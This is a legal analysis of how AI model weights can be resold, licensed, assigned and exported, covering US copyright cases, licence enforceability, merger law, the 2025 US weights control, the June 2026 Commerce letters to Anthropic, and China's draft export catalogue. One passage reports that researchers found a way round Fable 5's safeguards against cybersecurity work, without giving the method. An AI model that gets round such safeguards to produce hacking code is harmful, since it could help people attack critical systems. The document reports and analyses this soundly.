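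Owning a digital copy does not necessarily give someone the right to send it to a buyer. ReDigi ran a market for second-hand iTunes songs. Its software moved each song to a server in small packets and deleted each packet from the seller's computer as it went. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), the Second Circuit held that this still made a new copy on the server. The first-sale doctrine lets an owner dispose of a particular copy, such as the disc or drive that holds it, but does not let anyone reproduce it.

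If copyright protects the weights, *ReDigi* means that an owner could mail Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes on a hard drive but could not send the file over a network, even if it deleted the original. Running the model would also raise a copyright problem for the buyer, because the computer must first copy the weights into memory. US copyright law lets the owner of a computer program make copies that are essential to running it, but whether that exception covers weights depends on whether they count as a program.

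If something inside a model were patented, lawfully holding the weights file would not give someone the right to pass on copies either. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a farmer bought patented soybeans and planted them to grow more. The US Supreme Court held that patent exhaustion let him eat or resell the beans he had bought, but not produce new ones. Sending a weights file looks more like planting a bean than reselling it, since the recipient gets a new copy. But few patents would cover the file itself, as the previous section explained.

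EU law gives software resellers more freedom. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), Oracle's customers could download its database programs under perpetual, non-transferable licences. UsedSoft bought unwanted licences and resold them, and its customers downloaded the programs from Oracle's website. The EU's Court of Justice treated the original deals as sales, because customers had paid for a permanent right to use a copy. Oracle had therefore exhausted its right to control resale, despite the licence terms.

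The court required the seller to make its own copy unusable when it resells. The judges recognised that a software company would struggle to check this, but noted that it could use technical measures such as product keys. Checking is harder with weights, because a plain weights file has no product key and the developer cannot see a customer's backups. It is also unclear whether a seller that had fine-tuned the model would have to disable the fine-tuned version, which is a separate file made from the original.

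The same court refused to extend this rule to e-books. Tom Kabinet, a Dutch company, ran an online club that sold "used" e-books to its members. In 2019 the court classified this as communicating the books to the public, and a sale does not exhaust the copyright holder's right to control such communication. Like model weights, e-books do not deteriorate with use, and the court reasoned that second-hand copies are therefore perfect substitutes for new ones and would hurt authors more than second-hand paper books do.

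Whether a customer in Europe can resell weights therefore depends on how the law classifies them. If they are computer programs, a customer that bought a permanent copy could resell it under *UsedSoft*. If they are protected as some other kind of work, *Tom Kabinet* would probably prevent an online resale. A developer's most natural argument for copyright, that weights are software, would also give paying customers a right to resell them. Developers can avoid this by licensing for a limited term or by selling only access. Both rulings remained part of English law when the United Kingdom left the EU, though the higher courts may now depart from them.

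### People who never agreed: the LLaMA leak

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and supplied the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan, so Meta had no central server to shut down. By mid-March, programmers had adapted the smaller versions to run on a laptop.

Anyone who applied for the weights and then leaked them broke an agreement with Meta, but the people who downloaded them from the link had made no such agreement. After Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, the site removed a tool for downloading the weights, but copies kept circulating on BitTorrent. That July, less than five months after offering LLaMA to researchers for non-commercial use only, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

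A licence may try to bind downloaders by treating use as agreement, as Llama 3.2's does. American courts then ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce terms that appeared below the download button, where users had no reason to scroll. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the same court enforced a website's terms against a company that knew them and had repeatedly taken data from the site. Someone who finds a licence file in the same folder as the weights is therefore easier to bind than someone who downloads the weights alone under another name.

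Developers can also require their licensees to bind the next recipient. The OpenRAIL licences, which allow free distribution but prohibit listed harmful uses, require anyone who distributes the model to include those prohibitions in their own agreements. This can produce a series of contracts from the developer to the latest user, but the series ends if anyone uploads the weights without the terms.

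An outsider who knows about a licence agreement and persuades the licensee to hand over weights in breach of it may commit the tort of interfering with a contract, which English law also recognises. This might help a developer against a competitor that paid an insider for the file, but it offers little against someone who found the file online.

### How much are the terms worth?

Henderson and Lemley call the terms of use for AI models a "mirage". The previous section covered two of their grounds, that the weights probably lack copyright and that US copyright law may displace the contract claim. They also doubt that any other legal claim could replace copyright and contract. Courts have occasionally let restrictions follow a physical object or a piece of software from owner to owner, but such restrictions need some property to attach to. The US anti-hacking statute does not help either. Since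 *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it has not applied to someone who merely misuses information they were allowed to access, and a person with a published model already has the whole file.

Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than bans on competition, because a term such as a narrow ban on impersonating real people concerns harm to others rather than control over copying. They would still prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act instead relies on licences. It requires providers of large systems to include a licence term that the licensee must keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence of anyone who removes that ability, though revocation does not delete copies of published weights.

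One reply, which Henderson and Lemley themselves accept, is that companies may comply rather than become the test case. Kimi K3's hosting clause suits this kind of pressure. Cloud companies have to advertise the models they sell access to, so Moonshot can easily find out, and their business customers are likely to ask whether they have the right to offer the model. The clause may earn Moonshot money even if a court would never enforce it. The same terms would have little effect on an anonymous individual with a rented server.

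A developer's position is also stronger when it has signed a contract with a known customer. Much of the case against AI terms of use concerns standard terms that a company posts publicly, often without making anyone read them. Henderson and Lemley found a demonstration page for one of Stability AI's models that linked to no terms at all. A bank that negotiates a confidential licence for a developer's private weights, with an agreed sum payable for any disclosure, cannot plausibly argue that it never accepted the terms.

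European law also leaves more room for contracts that restrict the use of unprotected material. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison company ticked a box accepting the terms of Ryanair's website, then collected flight data from it. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, the Database Directive does not prevent its owner from restricting its use by contract. National contract law still decides whether the terms are valid. An American court that takes the strict view of copyright's reach might well refuse to enforce similar terms.

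*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* notes that courts have not tested the responsible-use clauses, so both sides of this argument are predicting what judges will do. Some scholars worry more that companies will obey unenforceable terms than that they will ignore them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Such a penalty would make it riskier to draft a broad ban on transfer merely to frighten users.

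### Assigning a licence

A licensee may want to transfer the licence itself, not just a copy of the weights. American courts treat non-exclusive patent and copyright licences as personal to the licensee, who cannot assign them without the owner's consent even if the agreement does not mention assignment. This rule lets owners choose whom they deal with. Without it, a small start-up that received a licence on favourable terms could pass it to the developer's largest competitor.

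Under ordinary contract law, by contrast, a party can usually assign its rights unless the contract forbids it or the assignment would materially affect the other side. If copyright protects weights, which is uncertain, a licence that is silent on assignment probably cannot be assigned. If it does not, the licensee may be free to assign the licence, unless it also covers patents or a court finds that its confidentiality duties make it personal to the licensee. A developer can avoid this doubt with an anti-assignment clause, which forbids a party to pass on its rights without consent. In China, a party needs the other side's consent to transfer all its rights and duties under a contract, even without such a clause.

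### When a merger counts as an assignment

These clauses often fail to cover the sale of the licensee itself. If a buyer acquires the licensee's shares, the licensee remains the same legal person and has assigned nothing. A merger may produce a different result, depending on which company survives. In a forward triangular merger, the licensee merges into a subsidiary of the buyer and ceases to exist, and its contracts pass to the subsidiary. In a reverse triangular merger, the subsidiary merges into the licensee, which survives and keeps its contracts under a new owner.

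The Delaware Court of Chancery, an important court for American company law, considered a reverse triangular merger in *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche Diagnostics* (2013). Roche had acquired BioVeris, whose agreement with Meso Scale forbade assignment "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (Gallardo, 2013) explains that Meso Scale relied on earlier Delaware cases in which forward mergers had breached similar clauses. The court distinguished those cases because BioVeris survived the merger. Under Delaware's merger statute, rights pass from the companies that disappear to the one that remains, so BioVeris had kept its own rights.

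Meso Scale had alleged that within months of the merger BioVeris laid off all 200 employees, closed its Maryland facility and told customers its product lines would end. In an earlier ruling in 2011, the judge thought it plausible that the clause covered a merger that worked like an assignment in practice. His final decision rejected that reading, partly because lawyers generally understood that a reverse triangular merger did not assign anything.

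A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991). The buyer had used a reverse triangular merger to acquire a company with an Oracle software licence, and the court treated the merger as a transfer of the licence. The Delaware court declined to follow that decision. Gallardo found only one other court that had cited the *SQL Solutions* holding with approval, a New Jersey federal court in 2012. He advised buyers to consider asking for consent when an important licence was at stake. That advice suits a model developer's customers, because many of their licences are governed by Californian law and might come before a Californian court.

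A licensee can break its licence even if its ultimate owner stays the same. In *Cincom Systems v. Novelis* (2009), a manufacturer reorganised its subsidiaries, and the one that held a software licence merged into another. The program stayed on the same computer in the same plant, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the licence had passed to a new legal person without the software owner's approval. A company that holds a licence to private weights could make the same mistake during a routine internal reorganisation, even if nobody copies or moves the file.

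A developer that wants a say in the sale of its customer therefore needs a change-of-control clause, which applies when the customer's ownership changes, whatever form the deal takes. Anthropic's ownership rule has a similar effect. A change-of-control clause is usually less necessary in a public licence, because the buyer itself can download the model and accept the licence.

Problems arise when the buyer is a company that the licence is meant to exclude. Llama 4's 700-million-user test counts users in a fixed month before the model's release, so it may not cover a start-up that a much larger company buys years later. Kimi K3's test counts the revenue of the licensee's current affiliates. If Amazon bought a start-up whose product ran on Kimi K3, the start-up would apparently need an agreement with Moonshot from the day the deal closed, even if the product had not changed.

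## United States export controls on models and model weights

Export controls can forbid a transfer that both parties want and that the model's licence allows. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. From January 2025 to November 2026 these regulations listed the weights of the most powerful models as controlled, though BIS never enforced that control. In June 2026 the department instead ordered Anthropic, by letter, not to let foreigners use two of its models without a licence.

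### What counts as an export

The regulations apply to items, which may be goods, software or technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An American item stays subject to the regulations after it leaves the country.

If an American developer copies unpublished weights from servers in Virginia to a data centre in Frankfurt, it has exported them, because it has sent an item out of the United States. This is true even if the developer owns the servers at both ends. Sending the file on from Frankfurt to Singapore is a reexport. If the Frankfurt data centre passes the file to another German company, or starts using it for a different purpose, that is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

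An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If the developer shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to India, the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This "deemed export" rule covers only disclosures to a "foreign person", a term that excludes US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum. The term is therefore narrower than "foreign national", which Anthropic and much of the press used in June 2026.

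A deemed export requires someone to release technology or source code, either by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or by sharing it in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so the classification of weights matters here, as it does in copyright. In 2025 BIS placed weights in the technology part of its control list.

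Sending unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if strong encryption protects it all the way to the intended recipient and the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of model weights in Frankfurt without exporting them. Running the model there would require decrypting the weights, however, and the exception would then probably no longer apply.

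The largest exclusion is for published material. Technology and most software fall outside the regulations once the public can obtain them "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from an open website. Weights under the MIT licence easily meet this test. The first LLaMA would not have met it, because Meta sent the model only to researchers it had approved. Licences such as Llama 4's are a less clear case, because anyone can download the files but some companies are not permitted to use them. BIS never had to decide whether such terms restrict dissemination.

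### The January 2025 control on weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS used training operations as a rough measure of how capable a model is. It chose this threshold partly because companies around the world already stored weaker models, so controlling them would achieve little.

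BIS illustrated how to count operations with a simple model that uses every weight to process each piece of data. Each weight accounts for six operations per piece, two when the model makes its prediction and four when training corrects it. By that formula, a model with two trillion weights reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token and would reach the threshold after more tokens.

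Operations used in later training also counted toward the total, as did those used to train other models in some cases. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model as well. Suppose a developer trains a private model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and uses its unpublished answers for a fifth of the training of a second model, which takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Each figure is below the threshold, but the second model's total would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the control would cover it.

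BIS excluded published weights from the control, along with private models weaker than the best open-weight model. It counted a private model as weaker if its training used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. BIS excluded these private models because an adversary could download something better. The best open-weight model could come from any country, so a strong enough release by a Chinese company would have freed some American companies to export private models.

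### How much fine-tuning was allowed

A company could also fine-tune a published model, keep the new weights private and export them without a licence, provided that the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the benchmark just described, whichever was higher. (In its explanation of the rule BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding text has 2.5 × 10²⁵, as does the National Law Review's summary.)

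Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and that this model is also the benchmark. A quarter of that total is 2 × 10²⁵, which is below the fixed figure, so the allowance is 2.5 × 10²⁵. If a company adds 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the new total of 1.02 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold, but the company may export the weights freely because its addition is within the allowance. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵ instead, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the addition exceeds the allowance, so the company needs a licence.

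If open-weight models improve and the benchmark rises to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance becomes 5 × 10²⁵. A company could then add 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and still export the result. The percentage matters only when the benchmark is above 10²⁶, and BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more operations than that when it wrote the rule.

### Who could have received the weights

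Sending controlled weights anywhere in the world required a licence or an exception. BIS made an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 allies, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, if they took specified security measures. These companies could hold the weights almost anywhere except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. For most other recipients, BIS would review licence applications under a presumption of denial.

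The rule let middle-tier countries buy some advanced chips under quotas but made no similar allowance for weights, because BIS feared the effects of even a single diversion. For example, a terrorist group that obtained a model might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

BIS also used a foreign direct product rule to claim authority over the weights of models that foreign developers trained above the threshold on advanced chips made with American technology. The weights remained subject to US rules even if they were later fine-tuned or quantized on other chips. Few companies could train at that scale without such chips, so the rule would have covered most of the world's largest private models.

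The rules on access and employment were more lenient than they would be in June 2026. BIS imposed no new restriction on using a model through an app or API, because it wanted the benefits of these models to spread while the weights stayed in secure places. American companies also did not need a licence to let their foreign employees handle their weights.

### Repeal without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed 4E091 and the claim over foreign-trained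 weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Most of the new rule concerns chips and remote computing, and it contains no substitute control on weights.

American law therefore has no general licence requirement for sending private weights abroad. An American developer can normally copy its weights to a customer's servers in Singapore without asking the government. The regulations still apply, however, because unpublished weights are an American item even if no list entry names them. The developer would need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to most companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign parties, or to someone it knows will use them for certain military or weapons purposes. The department can also send a particular company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for named transactions that would not otherwise need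 one, as it did with Anthropic.

### The Anthropic letters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities, and had safeguards meant to block most cybersecurity work. Officials then learned that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information came from a researcher at Amazon and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on.

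Anthropic received its letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 12 June. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, reported that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties. A wilful breach of the export statute can carry up to 20 years in prison.

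Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. The letter did not require this, but a company that sells access through a network rarely knows its users' citizenship, and Anthropic could not check it reliably at short notice. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign staff. A developer that cannot let some of its own engineers access a model has trouble maintaining it, however it handles customer access.

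Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. The first is the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, which allows the department to impose interim controls, including by telling a person that a licence is required. The second is a regulation, section 744.22, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

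Neither ground fits the order well. The statute applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment, and neither Mythos nor Fable had been through a public process of that kind. The military-intelligence regulation concerns named countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but called extending the restriction to all foreigners unprecedented.

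Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it believed that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with outside groups, including the US government, and nobody had found a universal way to defeat them. The company thought no developer could achieve perfect resistance, and warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

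According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, the two sides disagree about whether a government should restrict only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence rests on the first approach, which BIS also took in 2025 when it exempted private models weaker than the best published one. The argument for the second approach is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is strong for model weights but weaker for access, which the provider can cut off, as Anthropic did within hours, although users keep any exploit code they have already received.

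On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had been using. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter.

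### Is access to a model an export?

The June order assumed that letting someone use a model is a kind of transfer that the regulations can reach. Hoefer asks what the export would be: the weights, the act of producing an answer, or the capability itself. For the order to work as written, the department would need to establish four points:

1. The model is an item that the regulations cover.
2. As applied to users inside the United States, the item is technology or source code.
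3. Letting someone send queries to the model transmits or releases that item to them.
4. The user is abroad or is a foreign person.

The first point seems the easiest because a private weights file is at least arguably software or technology, but the order named the models themselves. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They also noted that technology must be information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter identified no such item. The department could reply that the weights are the information needed to use the code that runs them. It could instead call the whole model software, but if that software is object code, sharing it with an Indian engineer in California is not a deemed export.

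The claim about release is the most doubtful. A customer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract gets a summary but learns none of the weights. Ordinary use of a program does not reveal its source code either, which is why the regulations refer to inspection that "reveals" technology. Reddie similarly observes that access to a capability crosses the border while the weights stay in the United States.

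The department's best reply is that the model's output can be an export. If Mythos 5 writes working code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's servers, and a user in Moscow downloads it, software has left the United States. The regulations already control some software and technology for hacking, and it should make no difference that a model wrote the code. However, this argument supports requiring a licence only for particular answers, depending on their content and destination, and not for every conversation with the model. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the letter could be read narrowly, as an attempt to control such output, but Lutnick's wording goes well beyond that.

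Another reply is that a foreign company could use a model's answers to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group might do this after gaining access to Mythos. The report rested on a single source, and Anthropic denied that officials had raised the matter. Even if the fear was justified, the group would be training its own weights, which would differ from Anthropic's. It would acquire some of the model's ability without receiving the item that the regulations cover.

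The user's nationality raises few legal difficulties, but it would cause the most trouble in practice. If access is a release, an American law firm with a Canadian associate could be making a deemed export whenever the associate opens the program. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality, which few software companies have.

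### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

BIS itself had taken a different view for years. In three advisory opinions, which answer companies' questions about the regulations, it did not treat remote use of computers and software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. The 2009 opinion concerned companies that rent out computing capacity. BIS reasoned that the regulations do not cover this service because the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. If the customer uses the machines to process controlled designs and sends the results abroad, the customer is the exporter.

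In 2011 BIS applied this reasoning to the foreign staff who maintain such a provider's machines. The provider was not exporting its customers' data, so it did not need a deemed-export licence merely because a foreign administrator worked on the system. The 2014 opinion extended the approach to software that customers use over a network without downloading it. Such software is the closest comparison to Fable 5, which runs on a provider's servers while customers see only its answers.

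The opinions remain on the BIS website and companies have relied on them widely, but they are weaker than a regulation. Each addresses the facts one company presented, and none of those companies was offering a system that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. BIS could withdraw the opinions or distinguish a model that writes dangerous code from a program that stores invoices. It has done neither in public, and an abrupt change of position in a private letter gives other providers little idea which services are now affected.

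Two other developments support the older view. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors doubt that BIS already can. Supporters of the June order could answer that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt. To restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for the chips installed in them, not for each customer who logs in. This suggests that BIS is more confident of its power over hardware than over access.

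As the regulations are worded, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export. The department may still have more power to restrict access than this wording suggests, because a court might read the 2018 Act's provision on emerging technologies more broadly than the regulations, and judges often hesitate to second-guess national security decisions.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

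Plaintiffs usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that misread the law. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export statute from that Act's public comment requirement and its rules on judicial review. A company in Legion's position therefore has to show that the department plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is considerably harder than showing that it gave poor reasons.

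No court is known to have ruled on Legion's argument. The order was lifted a week after the complaint, leaving little for a judge to undo, and federal courts generally dismiss cases in which nothing remains at stake. They make exceptions when a defendant could easily resume the conduct, or when the government's actions are too brief for a court to review before they end. The 18-day order could plausibly qualify for the second exception, but Legion would also have to show a reasonable prospect that the same thing will happen to it again.

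The episode has left developers with an unresolved legal risk, because no court has ruled on whether the regulations cover access to a model. A company that receives such a letter has to decide within hours whether to comply, and the penalties make it unlikely that any large developer would keep its model running to test the law.

### Publishing weights and free speech

The department cannot use the same letters against published weights, because the regulations exclude them. To restrict publication, the government would first have to change that exclusion. There is a precedent from the 1990s, when the regulations controlled encryption software even if its author wanted to publish it. Two academics challenged those controls as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

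Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post its source code online for other researchers. The government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm time limit and no adequate court review. American courts are especially suspicious of such prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

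The judgment never became a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the rules before the larger panel decided.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export his printed textbook, which contained such a program, without a licence, but that he would need one to export the same program in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also makes computers do things and that national security can sometimes justify restricting it, but found that the evidence did not settle whether a restriction was justified in this case. It sent the case back to the lower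 court because the export rules had changed since that court's decision.

A developer that wants to publish weights could argue that it is in Bernstein's position. Weights are information, and publishing them lets other researchers study how a model works, test its safety and build on it. BIS relied on these benefits in 2025 when it did not control open-weight models. A system that let officials delay publication indefinitely would have the defects that troubled the Ninth Circuit panel.

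The government would reply that nobody reads weights as people read source code. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that it was not deciding that all software is expressive, and its reasoning relied on programmers' ability to understand source code. Weights are more like object code, because computers run them and researchers need special methods to interpret them even partially. A court might therefore treat a licence requirement as a restriction on what the file does, and uphold it if it served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit took this approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where it accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against a website that distributed it.

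Even under the more lenient test, the government would need evidence that publishing a particular kind of model would cause real harm and that a licence would reduce it. This would be hard to show if comparable weights were already available from a foreign developer. The case would be stronger for a model far ahead of anything published, particularly if the government had tested its ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

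These cases are much less helpful to a provider of access. Restricting who may use Fable 5 does not stop Anthropic from publishing anything about the model, although customers could argue that the order prevents them from receiving the model's answers. A developer that wants a ruling on weights would probably sue before publishing them, as Junger did. If it waits until after it uploads them, the files may remain on thousands of computers even if the government wins.

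## China's proposed export licences for model weights

On 16 October 2026, China proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending the weights of their largest or best models abroad. The United States removed its own, unenforced control on model weights the following month. The Chinese draft is not yet law. Its comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. But a temporary duty to register exports of the same technologies took effect on the day of the proposal.

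### The catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology maintain a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which they have revised several times since 2001. Exporters may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract.

The catalogue does not explain how officials review applications, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of the current version. A separate regulation on technology trade sets out the procedure. A developer that wanted to sell restricted weights would first apply for a letter of intent, and could hold substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer, including on price, only after receiving it. It would then submit the signed contract, which would take effect when the ministry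 granted the licence.

AI first appeared in the catalogue in August 2020, when the ministries added personalised recommendation and AI interface technologies. The first Trump administration was then threatening to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American assets, and the new entries gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the recommendation algorithm.

The October draft, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit six of the 23 and restrict the other 17. The prohibited group includes AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Most models that developers sell or publish would be restricted, if they are covered at all.

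### Which models need a licence

The main entry covers the core technology of any large model that passes one of three tests:

1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten.

Core technology covers every item the draft names separately, from weights to training methods. A developer would need a licence to export any one of them, even without exporting a complete model.

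No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had passed the first test. ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers have less computing power than their American competitors, and many save it with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, as its name indicates, but uses only about 95 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, the ratio in the American rule, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 175 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights for every token would reach that total after about 7 trillion tokens.

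The parameter test covers such models because it counts every weight, active or not. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have none, but all four have models near or above one trillion, and their next releases could exceed two trillion. Developers choose the number of parameters, so one could stop at 1.95 trillion to avoid the test.

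The ranking test is the hardest to apply. A model meets it if mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations, or large industry platforms, rank it in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The ministries have not named a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. A DeepSeek model far below both numerical thresholds might qualify because of its training efficiency or worldwide usage. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the test uses the model's ranking at the time of export. A developer that agrees in January to deliver weights in April therefore cannot know when it signs whether it will need a licence, since its model may drop out of the top ten or enter it on a new benchmark.

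Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well above the draft's parameter threshold, but Moonshot published its weights in July and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner K3's unpublished checkpoints or training methods. A Chinese company that fine-tuned K3 and supplied the new weights privately to a customer in Singapore would apparently need one too, because fine-tuning does not normally change the number of parameters.

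### "Important data"

Press reports and lawyers differ on whether the draft covers only models trained on sensitive data. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times described it as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. On that reading, a developer that avoided such data could export a model of any size without a licence.

The official annex treats training on important data as a separate ground for control, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A model that passes any of the three tests needs a licence whatever its training data, and a model trained on important data and then offered as a service can need one however small it is. Akin also lists the data ground separately from the tests, so the press account is almost certainly wrong on this point.

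Important data broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Regulators have worked out detailed criteria for only some industries and are furthest ahead in carmaking, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a guide for Chinese equipment exporters. A small industrial model trained on important data could require a licence even if the data never left China.

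There are two exceptions. The first applies if the public could lawfully obtain the data. The second applies if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and did not substantially improve core research ability in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. Neither exception covers a model that meets one of the three tests, because those tests apply independently. The draft would prohibit the export of any model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

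### What counts as sending a model abroad

The Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, published in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), focus on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table applies this question to a model that passes one of the three tests.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
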